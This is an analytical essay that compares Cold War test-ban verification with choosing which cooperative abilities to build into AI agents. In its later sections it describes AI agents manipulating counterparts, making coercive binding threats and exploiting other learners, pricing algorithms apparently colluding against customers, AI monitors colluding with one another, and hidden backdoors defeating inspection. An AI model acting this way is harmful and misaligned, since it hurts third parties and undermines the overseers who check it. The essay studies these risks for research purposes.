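# Arms control verification as a model for choosing which cooperative abilities to build into AI agents

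## What is being compared

Arms control verification means judging whether a party to a treaty is keeping it, using monitoring data and other evidence. Monitoring is the collection of that data from satellites, sensors, inspectors and records. Since about 1960, governments have paid for better monitoring technology, partly so that rivals who distrust each other can still sign agreements. The standard example is seismology, the study of waves that travel through the Earth, which lets one country detect another's underground nuclear tests.

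Some AI researchers want developers to give similar priority to abilities that help AI systems cooperate with people and with one another. The seismic networks seem to be a precedent, since governments developed the technology because it could make agreement easier. But a sensor is very different from a skill inside an AI agent, so it helps to understand how each works before asking whether the history of one can guide decisions about the other.

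### From an explosion to a government's judgement

When a bomb explodes deep enough underground, no radioactive debris reaches the surface, and the shaking of the ground becomes the main evidence. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how analysts interpret it. The blast sends a pressure wave through the Earth, much as sound travels through air. The wave reaches stations at different distances at different times, and analysts use those times to work out where it began. They must first decide which signals on different records came from the same event, because about ten earthquakes a day make waves as large as those from the first fully contained American underground test, a blast of 1.7 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Then they must tell bombs from earthquakes. Around 1960, the accepted clue was the direction of the ground's first movement.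 An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake first moves it down at some stations.

Analysts then convert the signal's magnitude, m, into the bomb's yield, Y, in kilotons. In 1959 American experts used the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, which gives about 19 kilotons for a magnitude of 4.75. Later measurements put the same magnitude at about 10 kilotons for the Nevada test site and only 2.5 for the main Soviet one, because the rock differs.

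Sometimes it took less than a day to detect a test and decide how to respond. On February 2, 1962, American monitors picked up a Soviet underground test in Kazakhstan. According to the State Department's *Minutes of White House Meeting, February 2*, the CIA briefed President Kennedy that same day, and the meeting decided that the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear weapons, should announce the test. This test was easy to identify because it was large, at 40 to 50 kilotons, and took place in a region with few earthquakes. Two months earlier, American seismologists had done much worse with a 3-kiloton American explosion in New Mexico. Richards and Zavales recount that the data put it about 130 kilometers underground, where it would have been mistaken for an earthquake, although its actual depth was about 350 meters.

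A cheater could also try to muffle the signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated in 1959 that this could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, while a government panel the same year thought ten was more likely. Decoupling is still a concern. On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear blasts (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to allegations that China is secretly testing this way.

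### Three inspections or seven

The obvious way to resolve the doubt that seismology left was to inspect the site of a suspicious event. American negotiators wanted a yearly quota of on-site inspections, but the Soviet government feared that the inspectors would spy. According to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, but the number of inspections came to stand for the whole dispute.

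The American figure for annual inspections looked scientific. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) explained that as chief American negotiator he had defended it with a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had put such events at no more than sixty a year, which gave twelve inspections. American scientists expected more, and a hundred events gave twenty. Better data then let Washington come down to eight or ten. But nothing in seismology yields the ratio of one in five, and Dean's second argument did not depend on seismology. With only two or three inspections a year, he said, the United States would in effect have one, because it could never risk running out. His Soviet counterpart rejected any scientific link between events and inspections. When Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, stood by eight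 to ten, Khrushchev replied that inspection was unnecessary and that he had offered two or three only to reach an agreement.

A rough calculation shows the difference between seven inspections a year and three. Suppose that sixty suspicious events occur in a year, that six of them are secret tests, and that inspectors pick sites at random and always recognize a test site when they reach one. Seven visits would then have about a 54 percent chance of catching at least one test, and three visits about a 28 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. Whether either chance is high enough depends on how much a Soviet leader would mind being caught and how much harm a few undetected tests could do.

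Kennedy's advisers drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. At a White House meeting on February 18, 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted the figure of about sixty suspicious events and thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would rule out a significant test with high enough probability, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). CIA director John McCone wrote in rebuttal that the Soviets could plan a whole series of useful tests without being detected.

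So people chose how much doubt to accept, though instruments narrowed the choice. The American demand fell from twenty inspections to seven as the data improved. But Richards and Zavales judge that Congress would probably have refused a full ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

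Some of the doubt that helped prevent a full test ban was mistaken. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s the number was known to be about zero. Research had removed the doubt, but only after the chance to sign a full ban had passed.

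### Cooperative capabilities in AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions toward a goal with some independence, such as sending messages, making bookings, buying things or bargaining. Agents that act for different people will often meet in mixed-motive settings, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed a field of research on cooperation in such settings and sorted the relevant abilities, here called cooperative capabilities, into four groups.

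*Understanding* means taking account of what others believe, want and are likely to do. A self-driving car needs it to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed the car. Dafoe and colleagues define understanding by behavior, so an agent can have it in their sense without reasoning as a person does.

*Communication* means sharing information, as when two friends compare calendars instead of guessing when the other is free. It matters most where each party would cooperate if it expected the other to. In the Stag Hunt, a standard game, two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for the stag alone loses 1.2, and a hunter who goes for a hare gets 0. A hunter should therefore go for the stag only if the chance that the other will do so is above about 55 percent. If the other hunter credibly says he will go for the stag, that is enough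 to raise the chance above this threshold.

*Commitment* means making promises that others can rely on. A buyer and a seller who have never met use contracts and credit cards because either could cheat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so talking does not help. Suppose one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, the other player then gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it does better by cooperating.

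*Institutions* are the rules and norms that make cooperation routine, such as the convention of which side of the road to drive on. Unlike the other abilities, they belong more to a group than to any one agent.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish AI tools from AI agents. A translation program is a tool because two people who share no language use it to reach an understanding, but do the cooperating themselves. An email assistant that answers messages for its owner is closer to an agent. If the other person has one too, the two assistants do much of the cooperating. By this distinction, a seismograph is a tool, because analysts read its record, officials argue over it, and a government must decide before anything happens to a treaty.

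### The terms of the argument

Differential technology development connects arms control verification to the choice of cooperative abilities for AI agents. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, define it as efforts to change the order in which technologies arrive to reduce a particular risk. Their model is climate policy, which tries to bring low-emission technology forward. In other fields, the approach may mean delaying a technology that raises a risk, or speeding up one that defends against it or replaces it. It works only where someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing.

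How well this idea fits AI agents depends partly on the distinction between capability, what a system can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. A seismograph has no real propensities, but two agents equally skilled at reading a bargaining partner may use that skill quite differently. Dafoe and colleagues deal mainly with capabilities. They take agents' preferences as given and leave it to alignment research to make those preferences the ones people intend.

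The other distinction is between two meanings of "dual-use". In arms control it means usable for both civilian and military ends, as with nuclear material, which can fuel a power station or a bomb. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses this sense when he lists tracking dual-use items among the tasks that nuclear and AI inspectors would share. In discussions of AI the word usually means usable for both helpful and harmful ends. Something can be dual-use in the arms control sense without being dangerous. For example, the worldwide network of about 125 seismograph stations that the United States set up in the 1960s recorded earthquakes for geologists and explosions for the military.

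Commitment is an example of the newer sense. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other. If both swerve, they get 1 each, and if neither does, they crash and get 0. A driver who can visibly commit to going straight forces the other to swerve, and gets 1.5 while the other gets 0.5. This ability helps both drivers in a way, because it prevents the crash, but it also works as a threat. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that some cooperative capabilities are close to coercive ones, which use threats or force to get something from another party.

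No single text sets out the whole argument from arms control to AI agents. Assembled from these works, it runs as follows:

1. Parties that would all gain from an agreement often fail to reach one, because they misjudge each other or cannot trust each other's promises.
2. Governments deliberately advanced monitoring technology that reduced such doubts between states, and this made some agreements easier to reach.
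3. A cooperative capability in an AI agent does for the agent's dealings what monitoring technology did for states. *Disputed, because a sensor informs people who then decide, while an agent uses its skill to act.*
4. Cooperative capabilities are as safe to advance as monitoring technology was. *Disputed, because a sensor has fewer harmful uses than general reasoning or the modeling of other minds.*
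5. Developers and funders can recognize cooperative capabilities in advance and can affect when they arrive.

Conclusion: developers and funders should advance cooperative capabilities in AI agents ahead of abilities that raise risks.

The comparison takes its account of why cooperation fails from Dafoe and colleagues, its precedent from the history of the test ban, and its reasoning about timing from Sandbrink and colleagues. The disputed premises are inferences from comparing these works. Baker and Daley also apply lessons from nuclear arms control to AI, but they ask how states could check each other's compliance with limits on AI development, for example by monitoring the chips that train large models. Evidence that such checking is feasible does not by itself show that an agent's social skills are good to build.

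There are four positions on this argument. The most favorable is that the precedent carries over, and AI developers should deliberately advance agents' cooperative abilities, as governments advanced seismology. Others hold that agents differ from sensors, because the skills that help an agent reach a fair deal also help it deceive or threaten. A third group thinks this contrast understates the risks of verification tools, since the access that proves compliance can also reveal military weaknesses. The last position is that the precedent applies to tools rather than agents, so it supports building AI systems that help people monitor, translate or mediate but leave the decisions to them.

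## The view that the precedent carries over

Dafoe and colleagues give the fullest argument for the most favorable position, which they call the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial. It holds that large, widespread gains in cooperative skill will tend, on balance, to make people better off. The hypothesis does not cover a case where one company's agents become much better negotiators than everyone else's.

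Dafoe and colleagues offer it as a baseline for others to test, and support it with two theoretical arguments and one from history. They list disarmament among the problems that better cooperation could help solve, but do not use verification as a precedent. The precedent looks apt because each of their arguments also applies to monitoring technology that both sides of a treaty own.

### Why wide gains should do more good than harm

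Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation as making the cooperating parties better off, so any harm falls on outsiders, such as the customers of two firms that agree to keep prices high. Dafoe and colleagues think it is plausible that the gains will often outweigh this harm when nearly everyone has cooperative skill, though they add that this depends on the social context and the kind of skill. Allan Dafoe, the lead author, later made a comparison with trade in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Two countries that begin to trade may take business away from a third, but the third can look for a better role elsewhere.

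Monitoring technology fits this argument easily. Two governments that sign a test ban both expect to gain from it, since either could refuse. Outsiders rarely lose, and a ban on atmospheric tests also spares them fallout. But a seismograph supports only this kind of agreement, while two skilled agents could agree on almost anything, including deals that harm outsiders.

The argument about coercion uses an analogy with chess, where neither player starts winning more often if both train equally hard. Likewise, if agents on both sides get better at threats and deception, neither should gain much at the other's expense. Improvements in cooperation add up instead of cancelling out, and they may reinforce each other, because a good cooperator does better with a good partner. People therefore have a reason to help others learn to cooperate.

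Seismology had both features. Seismographs also provide military intelligence, since the size of a rival's test is a clue to what bombs the rival can build. If both sides have good instruments, neither gets much of a lead this way, but each can be surer that the other is keeping a ban. Each side could also gain from the other's progress. For example, better American data led Washington to ask for fewer inspections.

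Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and then states. Dafoe and colleagues write that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, so better cooperative skills will plausibly favor large and inclusive groups. A seismic network similarly benefits from including more countries, because every extra station helps to locate a blast.

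This is the weakest of the arguments, because a structure can be effective without being good for the people in it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe himself said that the median person's health and welfare probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, when many of the cities and states in his example grew up. Dafoe and colleagues also think that competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions, so cooperation within groups grew alongside conflict between them.

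### Testing the cancelling argument

The chess argument matters most for AI agents because it is the one that deals directly with their harmful skills. An invented example shows when the argument works.

Ana and Ben are traders who bargain through AI agents. A perfect deal would be worth 100 to them together, but their agents find one worth only 60, which the traders split evenly. The agents can also bully. Each point of bullying skill moves 5 from the other trader to the agent's owner. Both agents have 2 points, so 10 moves each way and the transfers cancel out. Then a new AI model arrives that finds deals worth 80 and is also better at bullying.

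If both agents now have 4 points, 20 moves each way, the transfers cancel, and Ana and Ben get 40 each. But suppose Ana can afford a better version, so her agent has 6 points and Ben's has 3. Then 30 moves to Ana and 15 to Ben, leaving her with 55 and him with 25. Together they are still 20 better off than before, but Ben is worse off. In this example, he is worse off whenever Ana's agent leads by more than 2 points.

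Some threats destroy value instead of moving it. Say that each agent, on top of finding the better deal, can now ruin the other trader's reputation, which costs the victim 80 and brings nobody anything. The two agents are equally dangerous, but their powers do not cancel. If both carry out their threats, both traders lose 80. What matters is how often this happens:

| Average result per dealing | Ana | Ben | Together |
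|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Equal gains in coercive skill | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Unequal gains in coercive skill | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Both carry out destructive threats once in 20 dealings | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Both carry out destructive threats once in 5 dealings | 24 | 24 | 48 |

The traders break even if their agents carry out the threats once in eight dealings.

Dafoe and colleagues accept that their argument is strongest for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive coercion they rely on deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate. They argue that the world has not seen more destruction since the invention of nuclear weapons because leaders who have them have become much less aggressive toward each other. But that history could have gone differently. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that nuclear brinkmanship had arguably imposed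 expected costs worse than the world wars. Expected costs include the disasters that leaders risked but escaped, and anyone deciding whether to give agents destructive powers should count those too.

Even equal gains in skill may not cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled an attacker and a defender who both search a computer system for security flaws. The attacker finds A of the system's N flaws and the defender finds D, at random and independently, and the attacker can use only those the defender missed. The defender misses any given flaw with probability (N − D)/N, so the attacker has A × (N − D)/N usable flaws on average. With ten flaws, that average is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and zero if each finds all ten. Equal growth therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

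If an agent coerces people by finding weak points that they have left unguarded, equal progress could make agents more dangerous to each other for a while before it made them safer. This extends Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which covers software flaws and, similarly, ground invasions. They also found that the defender does better when the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which might happen if both agents run on the same underlying AI model. The detection of nuclear tests was well advanced by the early 1970s, but people's weaknesses are probably harder to work through completely.

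Maintaining a balance of threats also takes resources. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and the wars that still occur are long and destructive. With equal coercive skills, Ana and Ben each gain 10 from the new model, but they would lose all of that gain if each had to spend 10 per dealing to keep up with the other's bullying.

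### Abilities that might favor cooperation

Because harmful skills may not cancel each other out, it would be safer to advance abilities that are less useful for harm. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers can identify such abilities, and they suggest several candidates.

One such ability is skill at cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. The listener can ignore them if listening brings no benefit. In Chicken, a driver can announce that he will go straight, but the other driver can pretend not to have heard. Talk alone therefore does not force her to swerve, as a visible commitment would. The Moscow–Washington hotline was similar, because neither government had to believe what the other sent. They set it up because of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when officials sometimes needed over half a day to handle a single message from the other side.

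However, the listener has to judge correctly whether to listen. Suppose that a dishonest agent's advice brings its listener a gain of 1 in each of nine dealings and a loss of 20 in the tenth. Listening seems worthwhile after nine dealings, with a total gain of 9, but the tenth turns that into a loss of 11. It is also hard to ignore an agent that speaks for the only supplier of something you need. Cheap talk is safe partly because people believe it less the more their interests conflict, which also limits what it can achieve. Even if Khrushchev had repeatedly promised not to test underground, Washington would still have wanted seismographs.

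Trusted hardware that can verify observations is another candidate, because it helps an honest party prove what happened and does little for a liar. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could serve as evidence after an accident. This is the closest of their suggestions to a seismograph, because it supplies evidence and leaves the judgement to others. It could also put pressure on people who keep quiet, since a driver who refuses to hand over recordings will look guilty if honest drivers routinely do so.

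One difference from arms control is who controls the record. American seismographs registered Soviet tests without the Soviet government's consent, but a car's owner may be able to choose which recordings to release, and nine genuine recordings can mislead if the tenth is missing. Proof also helps blackmailers, who have to convince their victims that a compromising photograph is real. Trusted hardware shows only what a sensor picked up, which may reveal little about what an agent will do next. In 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described a related problem in which two AI systems might try to build trust by letting each other inspect their internal workings, but a hidden backdoor, a trigger that makes a system behave quite differently, could reverse the meaning of everything they saw.

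The last suggestion concerns commitments. A driver in Chicken can make a unilateral commitment to go straight, without anyone else's consent. A multilateral commitment, such as a contract or an arms treaty, takes effect only if all the parties agree, so a party that would lose by it can refuse. Requiring consent in Chicken would rule out the commitment to go straight but still let the drivers agree that both will swerve. Dafoe and colleagues therefore ask whether multilateral mechanisms favor cooperation.

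Consent protects people less when someone can already threaten them. In the game of Chicken, a driver who can commit to going straight has no reason to agree that both will swerve, and the other driver might accept a bad agreement because swerving alone would be worse. Contracts also rely on some coercion, since each party accepts punishment for breaking them.

Unilateral and joint commitments are also hard to separate. Dafoe and colleagues point out that several conditional promises, each made unilaterally, can amount to a joint agreement. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. But an agent that can bind itself to the promise "I will if you will" can probably also bind itself to the threat "I will unless you pay." A developer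 could deal with this by letting agents bind themselves only through contracts that the other side has signed. Agents could still escape the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players would want to sign.

### How the argument changed after 2020

Dafoe, Kate Larson and four other researchers took the case to a wider audience in a 2021 comment in *Nature*. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021), they thought that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. By 2025 Dafoe had softened this view, telling 80,000 Hours that almost any way of developing AI should produce some cooperative skill, because the skill is useful. He wanted it to arrive sooner relative to agents' other abilities, just as seat belts could have arrived earlier in the history of the car.

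This version is closer to the seismic precedent, where the research succeeded but came too late for the negotiators of 1963. Dafoe and colleagues had already given a reason to hurry in 2020, which is that cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, norms and protocols, and bad ones may be hard to change if AI systems settle into them early.

Dafoe still thought in 2025 that the hypothesis was "probably true," but he called cooperative skill a "dual-use capability" that would help antisocial actors as well as others. He also distinguished it from niceness. Today's chatbots may seem kind, but an agent that bargains for someone should be faithful to that person, who will not want it to be generous to the other side. So the case for spreading cooperative skill cannot depend on agents being kind.

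His main reason for promoting it was that the world could go badly wrong even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, because the owners might be rival great powers. He thought this concern outweighed the danger that AI systems assigned to check one another would collude, which he called probably one of the program's biggest downsides for safety. But he wanted researchers to examine the case for each part of the program separately, which is more cautious than supporting cooperative skill in general.

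One part he found promising would change the setting in which agents bargain. Two people would put their agents in a closed box that lets out only a proposed deal or a notice that they found none. Bargainers often withhold information for fear that the other side will exploit it, and the box would remove much of that fear. Soviet officials had a similar fear about inspectors.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which Dafoe helped to found, warns that work on cooperative intelligence might also give AI systems capabilities that could harm others. For 2025–2026 it awarded Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to develop ways of measuring coercive capabilities. Some of these capabilities also make an agent's commitments more credible. At the foundation's 2025 summer school, Cecilia Tilli presented a way to analyze agents' dispositions alongside their capabilities, whereas the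 2020 hypothesis was only about competence.

Other researchers have tried to build tests that reward the right skills. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) is a variant of the board game Diplomacy in which players divide their resources between conquest and the welfare of their own people. Its designers wanted skilled play to depend more on abilities that help all the players cooperate than on other abilities, so that getting better at the game would mean getting better at cooperation in particular.

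Dafoe and colleagues also asked in 2020 whether researchers could build tests of how coercive an agent is inclined to be. A benchmark in *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) addresses a closely related question with paired prompts about civic disputes. Some prompts ask an AI model for legitimate help, such as arguing one side's case, and others push it to leave out important facts or invent a consensus. The benchmark scores the model's ability, its behavior under pressure and its refusals separately, so a model does not count as cooperative merely because it refuses. A model that argues a case well may still invent a consensus when a user pushes for one, and a developer who spread the model's skills widely would spread that habit too.

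## The view that skills in agents are a different case

A developer could train a model to stop inventing a consensus, but the model would keep its skill at persuasion, and someone else could train the habit back in. Some researchers who want AI systems to cooperate therefore worry about the skills themselves. Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin, both affiliated with the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI systems, made this case at a seminar in March 2022. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022) summarizes their argument that even skills central to cooperation can make people worse off. One of their examples was the ability to understand others, which also makes it easier to manipulate them.

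Clifton and Martin urged the Cooperative AI Foundation to aim for differential progress. The foundation defines this as significant progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on capabilities that also serve deception, manipulation or disempowering other agents. Because the definition compares two rates of progress, it seems to allow some growth in dangerous skills if safer ones grow faster.

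The words "a wide range of environments" make the test demanding. A bargaining skill that helps two honest traders may fail if it also helps a cheat. A seismograph seems to pass more easily, because a hostile owner can do little with it. Clifton and Martin did not discuss arms control, so this contrast is an inference from comparing their goal with the history of the test ban. They also described their work on measuring cooperative intelligence as early-stage. The question is still open, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, invites research on how far developers can advance the beneficial capabilities ahead of the others.

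### Reading other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to model what someone else believes, wants and intends. Suppose Ben would pay up to 25 extra to get a delivery by Friday, and the faster delivery costs Ana 4. Ana's agent infers from his messages that he is in a hurry and offers Friday delivery for 10. Ana gains 6 and Ben gains 15. The same inference lets the agent charge 24, which leaves Ben a gain of only 1. If Ben is in no hurry, an agent that knows what worries him can invent a shortage and sell him the faster delivery anyway. He then pays 10 for something worth nothing to him, and he and Ana together are 4 worse off.

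The evidence on people is also mixed, as Street (2024) explains in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*. Children cooperate more as their theory of mind develops. But the ringleaders among school bullies have better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defend the victims. These are correlations, so they do not show that the skill makes anyone kinder or crueler.

Street also describes a negotiation game in which simulated agents scored higher with each extra level of reasoning of the form "I think that you think", up to five levels. Most people cannot reason beyond five levels, so an agent that did might reason in ways that even its user could not follow. Agents that model each other well might also exploit each other, escalate conflicts or collude, according to *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025).

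The seismograph is the nearest counterpart in arms control to theory of mind, since one government can use it to learn something that another may want to hide. But it records only movements of the ground, not what a rival leader fears or which lie he would believe. American officials had to guess at Khrushchev's motives themselves, whereas an agent with theory of mind would do some of that guessing for its owner.

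### Binding promises and binding threats

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an AI system could bind itself to erase any private information it receives, a promise people cannot make because they cannot reliably forget. Soviet officials might have been less afraid of foreign inspectors who could make that promise.

Clifton and Martin's other example was that the same ability strengthens threats. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the extortion works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore them afterward.

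Threats can also start a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents have found a deal worth 80, and each can bind itself irrevocably to a threat to refuse any deal that gives its owner less than 70. An agent that sees the other's threat before binding itself does best to accept the remaining 10, because refusing would bring its owner nothing.

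| | Ben's agent stays flexible | Ben's agent binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent stays flexible** | Ana 40, Ben 40 | Ana 10, Ben 70 |
| **Ana's agent binds itself** | Ana 70, Ben 10 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If both agents bind themselves before either sees the other's threat, their demands add up to 140 and the deal collapses. Let p be the chance that Ben's agent binds itself at the same moment as Ana's. On average, Ana gets 70 × (1 − p) if her agent binds itself and 40 × (1 − p) + 10 × p if it stays flexible. Binding is therefore still better for her whenever p is below 75 percent.

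If both agents reason like this, one stable result is that each binds itself three times in four. Both then make binding threats in about 56 percent of dealings, and each trader gets 17.5 on average instead of 40. In the other stable results, one agent always binds itself and the other always gives way, so the second agent's trader gets only 10 every time. As with the destructive threats in the earlier example, the losses do not cancel out when the agents are equally skilled, and the new ability can leave both traders with less than half of what they had.

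The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, also published under the name of the Effective Altruism Foundation, raises the question of whether transparency would slow such races. A country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device. But a driver in Chicken has less reason to throw out his steering wheel if the other driver cannot see him do it. Better monitoring could therefore discourage some dangerous commitments and make others more effective, which complicates the lesson from arms control. The agenda also raises the possibility that research on credible commitment will make threats more common and more successful. Human law already limits some threats. For example, people generally cannot arrange to go to prison if they fail to carry one out.

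A target can defend itself by refusing excessive demands some of the time. If Ben's agent accepts a demand for 70 only 55 percent of the time, Ana gets 38.5 on average from making it, which is less than the 40 she would get from an even split. But this defense works only if Ana's agent knows about the policy before it binds itself and the two agents agree on what is excessive.

The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offered a more general solution for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Its author has since reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still hopes the solution can prevent disaster when two commitments overlap slightly, as when one agent demands 45 out of 80 and the other demands 40.

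A seismograph has a much weaker effect on commitments. It makes a promise not to test easier to believe, because it would probably detect a breach, but it cannot stop a government that later decides to test. Perimeter, a Soviet system nicknamed "Dead Hand", is a closer match for a binding threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts that the Soviet Union built it to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated, and that people would have had little chance to override it once it was triggered.

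### Punishing others and shaping how they learn

Agents that cannot sanction, meaning punish those who break a rule, cannot uphold social norms, according to *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum. Suppose that secretly breaking a treaty brings a gain of 10. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than 10. With three inspections a year, and the 28 percent chance of detection calculated earlier, the penalty would have to be above about 36. With seven inspections, and a 54 percent chance, it would only have to be above about 19.

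Better detection and harsher penalties can both deter cheating, but harsher penalties can also be used for extortion. An agent that can credibly threaten a loss of 36 can demand up to 36 from someone who has broken no rule. A better seismograph does not give its owner this power. The closest its owner can come to imposing a penalty with it is to expose a test, as Washington did when it announced the Soviet test of February 1962. Exposure harms a country that has not tested only if the analysts have made a mistake.

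Opponent shaping means influencing how another agent learns. Many AI agents learn to repeat whatever behavior has been rewarded, so one agent can train another through the rewards it gives. For example, players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. If one player cooperates whenever its partner cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects, the partner learns that steady cooperation earns 3 a round and steady defection earns 1.

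Now suppose that, after its partner cooperates, the first player cooperates only 40 percent of the time. The partner still learns to cooperate, because cooperating earns it 1.2 a round and defecting earns it 1, while the first player gets 3.6. The exploitative rule differs from the fair one in a single number, so a developer who teaches an agent the fair rule has largely taught it the exploitative one. Exploitation can be more extreme against a real learner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a shaping agent averaged 3.96 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma while its opponent averaged 0.1, less than the opponent would have earned if both had always defected.

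The closest match in arms control is control over what others can find out. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* reports that the United States has accused China of frequently blocking data from Chinese stations in the international network that monitors nuclear tests. China responded by restating its commitment not to test. Blocking data can keep other governments ignorant, but it does not train them to act against their own interests, and stations in other countries keep recording.

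### When the cooperation is the harm

Cooperating parties may also succeed at other people's expense. In 2017, many German gas stations began using software that set prices based on data such as competitors' prices and the weather. According to a study described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, adopting the software raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors and by 9 percent across all non-monopoly markets, which strongly suggests that the programs learned to collude. This cooperation succeeded for the station owners but harmed drivers. The foundation's curriculum acknowledges that there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

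A tool that favors honesty can have the same problem. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025), which repeats Clifton and Martin's call for differential progress, lists reputation systems among the advances that may be especially useful for honest communication. But buyers of stolen credit card numbers also need honest sellers, and Dafoe and colleagues note that reputation systems help criminals cooperate on hidden online markets.

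*Welfare Diplomacy* could aim to reward skills that help all the players because a board game has a fixed set of players, and only their welfare counts. Agents that bargain over prices or land will also affect people who take no part in the bargaining.

Treaties between great powers can have the same fault. When China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, the Chinese Government (1964) called the 1963 test ban treaty a "big fraud" intended to consolidate the nuclear monopoly of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. According to the 1963 newspaper report *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, an American spokesman had already rejected a similar charge, calling the treaty a cooperative effort for peace and denying any specific agreement with Moscow to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

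In private, some American officials did hope to use cooperation with Moscow against China. In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman advised Kennedy that such cooperation might "compel China to stop nuclear development", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Senior officials were also interested in working with Moscow to arrange an "accidental" bombing of Chinese nuclear facilities, according to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014). But when Harriman raised the Chinese program with Khrushchev that July, Khrushchev would not admit that it worried him. China was right about what some Americans wanted, but these documents do not show that the Soviet government agreed to it.

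The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call the later effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons a case of superpower collusion. As Maddux and Macdonald (2017) report in *Article Review Forum 68*, they argue that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to share the burden of enforcement and to avoid being exploited by each other. But Coe and Vaynman think this works only if most other countries comply voluntarily. They think countries are more willing to give up the bomb if they expect the great powers to keep it from their rivals too, so outsiders may also gain. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, who reviewed their work, put more weight on Soviet fears about West Germany and the superpowers' wish to stabilize Europe.

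Monitoring technology does not remove this fault, because seismographs could have helped the superpowers verify a pact aimed at China as well as one that benefited everyone. But countries outside a treaty can often protect themselves better than customers can. China could read the test ban, denounce it, refuse to sign it and test a bomb. It could also join a later agreement, and according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it took part in the whole negotiation of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty from 1994 to 1996 and signed immediately after the United States. Outsiders would find it harder to object to thousands of quick, private deals between AI agents, since they might never learn of them.

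### Why the power to coerce does not rule out a skill

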